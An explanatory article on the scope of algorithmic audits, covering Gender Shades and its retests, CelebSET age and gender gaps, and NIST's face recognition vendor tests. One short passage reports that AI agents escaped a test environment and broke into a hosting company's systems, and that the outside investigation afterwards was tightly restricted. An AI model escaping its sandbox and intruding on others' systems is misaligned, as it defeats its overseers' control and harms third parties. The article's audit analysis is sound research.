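# The scope of algorithmic audits: focused and broad audits, and fixes that fit only what was tested

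## What an audit's scope is, and why it matters

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an automated system against a stated standard. Auditors use it to find harm or to check whether a system, such as a chatbot, face recognition or software that ranks job applicants, complies with a rule. The practice is modelled on the financial audit, in which an accountant examines a company's books for its shareholders, and on a type of field experiment from the social sciences. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes one such experiment, in which researchers answered job postings with similar fictitious résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than those with Black-sounding names. Many algorithmic audits test software the way those researchers tested employers.

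An audit's scope is the choice of which people, which task and which companies it will cover, made beforehand because no auditor can test everything. Scope matters after the audit as well as during it, because a company with a bad result has most reason to fix whatever the auditor measured. It has become more important as governments have adopted audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that New York City, California and the European Union all have laws that require audits or related assessments.

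### Who performs an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an evaluation as an audit only if the people running it work separately from the team that built the system, name a specific target, and intend the result to hold someone to account. This excludes a developer's routine testing and academic work on fairness in the abstract. Under this definition, a company can audit its own product with an in-house team or hire a firm to do it. An outsider, such as a university group or a newspaper, can also audit the product uninvited.

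Whoever pays for an audit often sets its scope. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, food and nursing homes. They concluded that when a company chooses and pays its auditor and also sets the scope, the audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself. One of their examples is HireVue, which sells job-interview software. It commissioned an audit and controlled what the audit covered. The auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

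A similar problem arose in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working in OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors choose their own metrics and adjust the scope as new issues emerge.

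Outsiders already have that freedom. What they usually lack is access, so they work with whatever an ordinary customer can get.

### How a black-box audit runs

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs, not the model or its training data. For example, software might turn a home-care nurse's conversations with patients into text for their medical records. If it garbles some patients' speech more than others', those patients end up with worse records. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four speech-recognition systems for this problem, using conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients.

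An auditor starts from a suspected harm, here the garbled records, and picks a standard, for instance that the software should make no more errors for one group than for another. Next comes a benchmark: a fixed set of test items with known answers. In this case the items are recordings, and the known answers are transcripts that a careful human listener has written out. The auditor plays every recording to every system and scores the output. The usual score for speech is the word error rate,

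WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The auditor then compares the rates for the two groups and publishes the result, usually with the names of the systems.

Error rates in *Decoding disparities* averaged 59% for Amazon's general transcription service, 62% for its medical one, 84% for OpenAI's Whisper and 99% for Meta's Wave2Vec. The researchers dropped Wave2Vec because it did so badly. All the remaining systems transcribed white patients more accurately than Black patients.

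Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers and found that extra test queries and computing power improved the estimate of a gap between groups more than seeing inside the model did. This suggests that black-box access limits the measurement of a gap of this kind less than one might expect, though their classifiers used synthetic data and were far simpler than a commercial speech system. An auditor can also estimate a gap well without learning what causes it.

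### Five choices that make up the scope

The most visible choice is which demographic groups to compare. The nurse-visit comparison was between Black and white patients. It did not cover patients with a Spanish accent or patients whose speech is slurred after a stroke. Less obviously, it also did not examine older Black women separately. They are an intersectional subgroup, meaning one defined by two or more attributes at once, and an average over all Black patients can hide a much worse figure for them.

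An audit's scope also includes the task it tests. Speech recognition is also used in voice assistants and dictation. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) describes African American users' difficulty getting this software to recognize what they want. A voice assistant can mishear a word and still set the right alarm, but a medical transcript with one wrong word may record the wrong dose, so a good score on either task is weak evidence about the other.

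The third choice is the audit target, which is the company or system that the audit names and tests. This audit had four targets from three companies. If the nurse's employer buys its software from a fourth company, the published figures do not describe what happens to her patients, and they put little pressure on that company.

People tend to overlook the metric. Word error rate gives a lost "um" the same weight as a lost "insulin". It also doesn't measure how users feel, though Mengesha and colleagues found that recognition failures left African American users feeling like outsiders. The way a metric is summarized matters too. Amazon's general service had an average error rate of 59% but a median of 39%, so a critic and a salesman could give quite different impressions by quoting different true figures. Many audits report an error gap, the difference in error rate between the worst-served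 and best-served subgroups, but a company can shrink the gap without improving anyone's transcripts, by serving the best-served subgroup worse.

The last choice is the period the audit covers. Its results apply to the versions on sale on the day of the test. Vendors update their models, often under the same product name, and patients start to mention drugs that did not exist when the auditor made the recordings. Unless the auditor explains when a benchmark is fit for use, nobody can tell when it has gone out of date.

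### The trade-off

An audit can target a particular demographic group, prediction task or company. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing facial recognition, argues that a narrow target can increase an audit's impact by focusing improvement on "the highest risk threats", but that it also limits how far that impact reaches and lets institutions "overfit improvements to the specified tasks".

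In the nurse's case, the benefit is that a finding like "Your software makes more errors for Black patients than for white patients" gives the vendor one number to bring down and a newspaper one number to print. Raji, Xu and colleagues make a similar case for precision in legal terms. They would have auditors ask, for example, whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than "Is there bias?" They argue that an auditor with a vague mandate produces results that are hard to understand and enforce.

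Limiting an audit's scope has two drawbacks. First, groups, tasks and companies outside the scope get no help. Second, the fix may be overfitted, meaning that it improves what the audit measured but not the wider problem that the measurement stood for. For example, if a medical software vendor lowers the number that the audit measured, people may take this as proof that the software now works for all patients.

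Companies can also overstate what an audit result covers without having fixed anything. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its photographs of faces.

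*Saving Face* presents the trade-off as something for audit designers to consider. Its evidence is limited to a test of three face-analysis services, in which two previously audited companies had small gaps on the audited task and large ones on another. The paper concludes only that audits "may" lead companies to fix just what auditors test in public. Judging how often this happens, and how much harm it does, requires looking at the cases.

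### Input-output audits and process audits

The words "narrow" and "broad" also have a second meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with the first. Mökander calls an audit narrow if it examines a system's outputs for different inputs, and broad if it examines how the organization behind the system assembles training data, trains its staff, tests before release and monitors afterwards. "Input-output audit" and "process audit" are clearer names, because these terms describe what the auditor examines, while scope as used above means how many people, tasks and companies the audit covers. Either kind of audit can cover a single team or a hundred vendors.

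An outsider can run an input-output audit without anyone's permission, whereas a process audit needs the developer's cooperation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also stresses this difference. But a process auditor can look for causes. In the speech example, that auditor would ask whose voices the vendor trained on and whether it checked error rates by dialect before release. The auditor might then find a fault that affects many groups, including groups for which nobody has recorded a test set. Mökander argues that auditors should build input-output tests into process audits.

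### Three meanings of overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data in hand so closely that it does worse on new data. Writers on audits use the word more loosely, for at least three outcomes. All three look the same if the auditor only repeats the original test. The auditor can distinguish them by also testing new items of the same kind and measuring something outside the audit's scope before and after the repair.

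| What happened | Original test items | New items, same group and task | Groups or tasks outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned the test items | Better | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| A real improvement stayed within the scope | Better | Better | Little or no change |
| The improvement came at something else's expense | Better | Better | Worse |
| The repair was general | Better | Better | Better |

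The most literal way to fit only what was tested is to learn the test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear example from a benchmark of 500 programming problems drawn from public code. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some of the problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task, because they had seen the material in training. OpenAI compares this to students seeing the exam beforehand.

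Such learning does not always happen. The 2019 *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* looked at more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in which contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same hidden test data. It found little sign of substantial overfitting when the organizers ranked the entries on data used only once. The results probably differ because the contestants got back scores, while the language models had seen answers.

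A drop in scores on new items also needs careful interpretation, since the new test may be flawed. OpenAI recommended a replacement for its discredited benchmark, then estimated in a later audit that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken.

An improvement that stays within an audit's scope is still real. Suppose the speech vendor collects thousands of hours of Black patients talking to nurses and retrains its model. Black patients whose speech wasn't in the training data also get better transcripts. Transcripts may not improve for patients with other accents or for customers of the vendor's rivals. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) make a related distinction for language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They write that adding data relevant to the tested task "is not a malpractice" in the way that training on the test data is, although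 it distorts comparisons between models. It is fair to call a repair like the vendor's overfitted only if someone presents it as a cure for the wider problem.

The most harmful outcome is an improvement that makes something untested worse. For example, the retrained speech model might now do worse on elderly patients. This would be an off-target effect, a change (good or bad) in a group, task or metric that the repair was not aimed at. Raji, Gebru and colleagues warn that optimizing for fairness on one axis can compromise it on another. In their milder example, a company could improve its scores by gender and ethnicity on their benchmark while still doing badly by age, which leaves the age problem unfixed but doesn't make it worse.

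If an auditor finds that repaired software serves elderly patients badly, they need a measurement from before the repair to tell whether the repair caused the problem or it was already there. A narrow audit rarely provides that measurement, because elderly patients were outside its scope. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether performance has changed. If a group has 50 test items, each scored right or wrong, and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or nearly 6 percentage points, so a 5-point deterioration between two such tests could easily be chance.

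Cheating requires intent, so none of these outcomes amounts to cheating on its own. A vendor that deliberately trains on an auditor's recordings could get the same score as one that includes them by accident among a million other files. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as emails or records of how each vendor assembled its data. A developer can also cheat by tampering with the audit rather than the model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They found that catching the switch depended most on access to the model's internal layers, which a black-box auditor does not have.

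## Commercial face analysis: naming three companies and testing one task

The clearest example of a narrow audit with quick results is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The audit covered products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a face-analysis service from the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women, and all three had improved sharply by August 2018. Later tests also covered companies and tasks outside the original audit, so we can ask how far the improvement extended.

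The audit tested gender classification, which labels a face "male" or "female". Face recognition is a different task, which matches a face to a particular person. Companies sell gender classification to programmers as an online service that takes a photograph and returns the label, often with other guesses such as the person's age. The auditors used the services as any programmer could, so this was a black-box audit. One auditor worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested.

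### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru needed new photographs because existing benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of 500 people. A product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

The replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The auditors chose countries where women hold a large share of the seats and most people have either quite dark or quite light skin. They labeled each face as male or female based on the person's name, title and appearance. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and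 the three darkest as "darker". They used skin type rather than race because skin color varies widely among people who identify as Black and racial categories differ from country to country.

Crossing gender with skin type gives four intersectional subgroups. This is the percentage of each that the products misclassified in April and May 2017:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
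|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper labels these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals add up only if each figure is the plain share of faces that the product got wrong.)

The size of the problem was visible only when results were split by both gender and skin type. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but it did very well on darker-skinned men, so nearly all of its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

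Bad photographs might have explained the pattern, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. The auditors therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, because they were consistent and included every skin type. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

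That check does not show that skin color causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarizes later experiments by Muthukumar and colleagues, who also found the lowest accuracy for darker female faces but concluded that skin type by itself has very little effect. If they are right, the four subgroups partly stand in for other traits, such as hair or makeup, so a company that added darker faces to its training data might not fix the cause of the errors.

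### Naming three rivals at once

The auditors released their results in stages, roughly as security researchers do when they tell a software maker about a flaw privately, allow some time for a repair, and then publish whether or not the maker has acted. On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent their paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018, first in a *New York Times* article on the 9th and then at an academic conference on the 24th. A video and a website presented the findings to people who would not read the paper.

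IBM issued a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, in time for the auditors to present its updated results at the public release. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

Naming three companies can put more pressure on each of them than naming one. A company audited alone can reply that the task is hard and that everyone's software has the same trouble. That reply is weaker when a competitor in the same table has a lower error rate, as Microsoft did in 2017. Once one company repairs its product, the other two look negligent, and customers choosing between them can compare their error rates. Newspapers also find a comparison between famous companies easier to report than a result about "vendor A". This explanation fits the sequence of events, in which IBM acted first and the other two followed within a day of each other, although the close timing of the last two could easily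 be chance.

Auditors can also face a backlash for naming companies. Buolamwini (2019) told a US congressional committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that she had met with "corporate hostility" after publishing research on bias in an existing product. The testimony came 16 months after the first audit named companies, and a second audit had by then named Amazon as well.

### The retest of August 2018

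In the second audit, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the *Gender Shades* benchmark through the three original products again in August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face software to police forces, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) | Error for darker women, August 2018 |
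|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 | 16.97% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.52% |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 | 31.37% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.50 | 22.50% |

The improvements at the three original companies are too large to be sampling noise. The benchmark has about 271 darker-skinned women, so the standard error on IBM's 2018 figure is roughly 2.3 points, while IBM's error for this subgroup fell by 17.7 points. No company closed its gap by serving the better-off group worse. Error for lighter-skinned men stayed at or near zero at all three, and each product's overall error fell by between 5.72 and 8.3 points.

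IBM, which responded fastest, had the largest remaining gap of the three. Face++ had the largest reduction, though it said the least publicly. The auditors searched only English-language blog posts and American media, so they could have missed a response in Chinese.

The error rates in the retest do not count failures to detect a face, because the auditors left out any photograph in which a product found none. Buolamwini describes coming to this research after face-analysis software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. A company could have reached an error rate of zero on this metric without addressing that problem.

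### Did the audit cause the repair?

The table can't be read as an experiment with three treated companies and two untreated ones, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini report that the unnamed companies lagged "significantly behind" the named ones, but this is only known to be true of August 2018. Amazon's error for darker-skinned women might have been 31% in both years, or it might have fallen from 50%. In the second case, Amazon, which had not been audited, would have improved more than IBM did. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can draw no conclusion about how fast Amazon and Kairos had been improving.

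The auditors picked Amazon for comparison because of its work with police, and Kairos partly because it had engaged with *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore knew about that audit and had good reason to expect that someone might test it next.

Another difficulty is that the "seven months" of repairs are counted from December 2017, when the companies received the paper, but the comparison of error rates starts in May 2017. The companies therefore had about seven months before they received the paper to improve for their own reasons, and IBM seems to have done so. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, the IBM architect Ruchir Puri says that his team had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, so the work began around the middle of 2017. He adds that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although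 the team did check it against the questions and the benchmark that Buolamwini had raised.

The evidence that the audit had an effect is stronger for Microsoft. In June 2018 the company announced its update as an answer to "recent concerns" about gender classification and skin tone, and linked to the *Gender Shades* project. It had expanded its training and test data, started collecting new photographs with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and revised the classifier. It reported cutting errors by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned people and nine for women. The auditors measured a fall in the error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.52%, a factor of about 14, which is roughly consistent with Microsoft's figures.

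As with IBM, it is unclear whether the audit caused Amazon's later updates. The second audit, which named Amazon, came out in January 2019. In March, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Launches Enhanced Face Analysis* (2019) reported better gender identification, which may have been a response. However, AWS (2018) had already announced improved gender labels in November, two months before the audit was published, and the March release was the fifth model update since the service began. Companies that sell machine learning update it all the time. The audits probably affected what the companies checked and what they fixed first, but there is much less evidence that the updates would not have happened without them.

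### Did the companies fit the benchmark?

The retest used the same 1,270 portraits as the original test, so the software might simply have learned them. The auditors had not given the benchmark to any company before August 2018, even though the first page of *Gender Shades* advertised a download. Withholding the files offered limited protection, because the paper described how to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) built a very similar set by collecting and labeling portraits from the same six countries. IBM also made a replica.

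Two tests of some of these products used faces other than the parliamentarians'. In the test of celebrities described below, Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gender gap. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) sorted faces by gender and by how attractive people find them, and Amazon's product was consistently accurate across all of these groups. At least for these two companies, the improvement seems to have carried over to new faces. There is no such evidence for IBM or Face++.

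*My Kind of Woman* also tested InsightFace and DeepFace, two face-analysis packages that neither earlier audit had covered. InsightFace misclassified 44.44% of the Black women in the "unattractive" category, and DeepFace misclassified 85.86%. These figures cover a narrower group than darker-skinned women in general, so they are not directly comparable with the 2017 results. Still, six years after *Gender Shades*, people could choose a package with a worse form of the fault that audit had made famous.

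IBM's response shows that a company can also choose a more flattering metric. IBM tested its new model on its replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors measured 16.97%. The figures differ because IBM's product returns a confidence score with each guess, and IBM counted only guesses scored above 99%. The auditors counted every face for which the product returned an answer and used the label with the higher score.

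Dropping uncertain guesses is reasonable if the customer's software will drop them too, as a shop counting its visitors might. But in the 2017 test, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If the new model behaved similarly, a 99% threshold would remove few lighter-skinned people from the calculation but many darker-skinned women, including many of those whom the product got wrong. Customers who used that threshold would get no answer for these women, and customers who used no threshold would get the auditors' error rate. IBM advertised a nearly tenfold reduction in error, about the ratio between 34.7% and 3.46%, but the error had halved when measured by the auditors' method.

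IBM's search for better data also harmed people who were neither in the benchmark nor customers for face analysis. To address the weaknesses that the audit had exposed, the company built Diversity in Faces, a large collection of faces taken from photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The photographs carried licenses that allowed reuse, but the people in them had not agreed to help train face-analysis software. Error rates don't measure loss of privacy, so a retest of the product would not have revealed this off-target effect, however many subgroups it covered.

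### Eighty celebrities and five tasks

Both previous audits had tested a single task. *Saving Face*, the 2020 paper that sets out the trade-off in audit scope, tested five, including gender classification and age estimation. Its benchmark, CelebSET, contains photographs of 80 celebrities, again divided by gender and skin type. In October 2019 the researchers used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, an American image-recognition company. Microsoft had been in both previous audits, Amazon only in the second, and Clarifai in neither.

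| Company | Earlier audits of gender classification | Gender error gap (points) | Age error gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2017 and 2018 | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 2018 | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | None | 19.10 | 11.21 |

The two audited companies had nearly eliminated the gender gap, while the third had not. The same two companies had gaps of almost 30 points on age, which no one had audited. Based on this contrast, *Saving Face* warns that companies may fix only what auditors test in public. The 2023 revision of the second audit's paper added a similar warning.

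The gender column supports a link between auditing and repair, though three companies are a small sample. Clarifai's gap shows that the celebrity photographs were hard enough to reveal a difference. The age column is harder to interpret.

Microsoft and Amazon each worked on age at least twice between the first audit and the CelebSET test, so it is not literally true that these companies repaired only the audited task. Microsoft's release notes for May 2018 list a significant improvement to gender along with improvements to age, glasses, facial hair, hair and makeup, and the company improved age again in April 2019. Amazon's November 2018 update covered age and emotion as well as gender. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves Face Analysis* (2019) announced more accurate age ranges in August, two months before the CelebSET test. None of these notices gives a figure or mentions subgroups, so the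 improvements may have been small or may have mostly benefited people whose ages the software already estimated well.

Some of the contrast between the columns is also arithmetic, because a low overall error rate limits the gap between subgroups. Suppose the four subgroups are the same size and a product is wrong on 0.5% of all photographs. Even if every mistake falls on one subgroup, that subgroup's error rate is only 2%, so the gap cannot exceed 2 points. For a gap of 29 points, a product must be wrong on more than 7% of the photographs. These products make so few errors in gender classification that the gap must be small, but enough errors in age estimation to allow a large one. This explains why the two gaps differ at Microsoft and Amazon, but not how gender classification became so accurate. The audits remain a possible explanation for that accuracy.

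Age is harder to judge from a photograph than gender. Random guesses of "male" or "female" are right about half the time, whereas an age estimate has dozens of possible answers, and celebrities in particular have reasons to look younger than they are. The subgroups in CelebSET also differed in age. If software is generally worse at estimating the ages of older people, a subgroup with more of them will have more errors, whatever their gender or skin type. A fair comparison would need subgroups matched for age.

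The small number of people is also a problem. If the 80 celebrities were split equally into four subgroups, each would have 20. Software that consistently misjudges one person's age would then add 5 points to that subgroup's error, however many photographs of that person were included. Two such people could account for most of Clarifai's age gap, but it would take about six to produce Microsoft's or Amazon's.

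There was also no earlier measurement of age, because the first two audits had tested only gender. Nobody knows whether Microsoft's age gap in 2017 was 15, 30 or 45 points. A figure of 15 would mean that the age gap grew as Microsoft repaired its gender classification, 30 that the gap had not changed, and 45 that Microsoft had made progress on age that CelebSET could not detect.

Clarifai fits the inference least well. No one had audited it, so if neglect by auditors caused large age gaps, its gap should have been at least as large as those of the other companies. Instead, it was less than half the size. A small gap does not necessarily mean the software is good, since a product that misjudges everyone's age about equally often will also have one. But the comparison does not support the idea that auditing gender left age classification worse than it would otherwise have been.

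The evidence is still consistent with a more modest version of the claim. The audits may have had less effect on which features the companies worked on than on whether they looked at subgroups when they did so. Microsoft and Amazon improved the accuracy of both gender and age, but the difference between subgroups almost disappeared on gender and remained large on age. Only on gender had anyone published the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women. To test this explanation, someone would have had to measure age accuracy by subgroup in 2017.

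Auditors cannot always repeat a test, because some companies withdrew their face-analysis product after an audit. Others put it behind a paywall, which makes the next test more expensive. The CelebSET results do not include IBM, Face++ or Kairos, so they do not show how far the repairs at two of the three original targets extended.

### Should anyone audit gender classification?

Some critics object to the task itself. Measuring how well software classifies people as "male" or "female" implies that software should do this, and a company that passes the audit can present its product as fair. Transgender people may find the practice harmful even when the measured error rate is zero, because the auditors decide from appearance which answer is correct. The software has no correct answer to give for people who are neither men nor women.

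Buolamwini and Gebru concede much of this. They call the binary labels a "reductionist view of gender" and use them because all three products did. They also note that the companies had not documented whether their software was supposed to detect a person's sex or gender identity, so it was unclear what a correct answer would have been. In her testimony a year later, Buolamwini cited research on the harms of binary gender classification and described transgender Uber drivers whom the company's identity checks had repeatedly locked out of their accounts. One of them had to take more than 100 checks in 18 months. Uber's checks compare a driver's face with an earlier photograph and do not classify gender, so both the checks and the drivers they locked out fall outside the scope of the first two audits.

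Some evidence supports the worry that audits make such products respectable. Microsoft used its improved scores to promote the product and kept offering gender classification for another four years. People also stretched the results to cover more than the auditors had tested. Microsoft presented the repair as an update to its "facial recognition technology", and Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) said the original study was about the accuracy of facial recognition software. A reader of either could easily have concluded that police systems for identifying suspects had been found faulty, or had since been fixed. The audits had not tested those systems, and a 2019 US government study found large differences between groups on that task too.

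But opponents of the technology found the audits at least as useful as its sellers did. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. The companies' own decisions also support this. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market altogether, a decision that Quartz traces in part to *Gender Shades*. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law on the subject. Although the audits measured accuracy, people evidently still asked whether the products should exist, and those who thought they should not could cite the audits' figures.

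### What became of the products

Microsoft eventually withdrew the feature it had repaired, closing gender and age estimation to new customers in June 2022 and giving existing customers until June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services, none of which depends on the error rate. Microsoft also stopped estimating emotions, smiles, hair and makeup as part of the same decision. The rest of the service continues, with some functions open only to approved customers. Its most recent updates, up to March 2026, mainly concern checks that the face in front of a camera belongs to a live person.

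Amazon took the other course. Its product was still classifying people by gender when *My Kind of Woman* tested it in 2024.

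## The US government's standing test of face recognition vendors

The two audits built on *Gender Shades* covered at most five companies and tested whether software could guess a person's gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs a much larger audit of a different task, matching a face to a particular person. Any developer in the world can enter, and the test has no closing date. The audit therefore covers many companies over a long period, but only one kind of task.

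### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. One-to-one verification compares two photographs, such as a new picture of a traveler and the one on an identity card. One-to-many identification compares a new photograph with a gallery, such as a police database of mugshots.

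A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. When face recognition is used to unlock a phone, a false negative is a nuisance, but a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false negative may help a guilty person, while a false positive can put an innocent person under investigation. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

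Most systems apply one threshold to everybody. If the software tends to give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another, the first group will have more false positives. A large gallery multiplies these errors, as an example in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. For someone who is not in it, the chance of a false match is roughly the gallery's count for their sex times the error rate per pair:

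women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 20%
men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.8%

(The exact figure for women is 18%, because some searches produce more than one false match.) Women have far more false matches even though men outnumber them four to one in the gallery.

### How vendors take the test

Before submitting its software, a developer adapts it to NIST's public programming interface and runs a validation package, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. On the main tracks, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries, so a vendor's poor results appear under its own name.

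NIST then runs the software on sequestered test data, which are photographs it keeps secret so that vendors cannot train on them. Like *Gender Shades*, this is a black-box audit, but NIST runs the software itself, whereas *Gender Shades* had to send its photographs to the companies' online services.

Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run the tests, stresses in the talk *Face Recognition* that they are not a certification. But Biometric Update reports that many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST evaluation. This gives vendors a commercial reason to enter the tests and to improve whatever NIST ranks.

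### The 2019 demographic study

NIST began reporting verification results by demographic group in 2017. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) published its largest study of the subject, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

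False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. In the application portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly. False-negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

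In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false-negative rates of any group but higher false-positive rates than average. An auditor who counted only false negatives (missed matches) would have concluded that the software served Black people best. Grother and colleagues complain that most reports on demographic differences count only false negatives.

The results differed as strikingly between vendors as between groups. Some algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. For identification, a few developers supplied accurate algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. They included the French company Idemia, which had publicly explained its method, and the Japanese company NEC, whose algorithm was by many measures the most accurate NIST had evaluated. An identification algorithm can avoid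 such a difference partly because it can judge a score against the scores of everyone else in the gallery.

An audit of only three companies could easily have missed the developers whose algorithms showed no gap, and so missed the evidence that a large gap is avoidable.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

NIST wrote in December 2025 that some developers had addressed demographic differences in error rates since 2019, but that leading algorithms still generally produce more false positives for Asian and African faces and for women. It also wrote that these gaps remain much larger than the gaps in false negatives.

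The new figures come from searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and four regions of birth. One algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the software more chances to err. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of people searched, the difference per comparison is about 60-fold.

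In June 2026, Grother presented another case. One algorithm produced a false match in one search in 16 for East Asian women, at a threshold where about one search in 500 produces a false match for Eastern European women.

The size of a gap also depends on how finely the auditor divides people. Grother charted how often one verification algorithm falsely matched two men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two Polish men and 1 in 1,550 for two Ghanaian men, a factor of about 15. NIST charted the same algorithm, at the same threshold, for both sexes and all ages. Those rates ran from about 1 in 16,000 for young Polish men (the two charts differ somewhat on this group) to 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. That is a factor of more than 200, so an audit of young men alone would have missed most of the gap.

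Vendors that improved are harder to name. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*, Idemia announced that its verification algorithm had near-identical false-match rates across groups in NIST's September 2022 results, and that this made it the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms. This was the company's own reading of the results. Its identification software already had no detectable gap in 2019, so a vendor with a small gap today may have had one all along.

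The ratio of false negative rates between groups was already modest in 2019, and overall accuracy has improved greatly since. In Grother's example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. As with gender classification, fewer errors overall limit the possible gap between groups in percentage points, although the ratio may not change.

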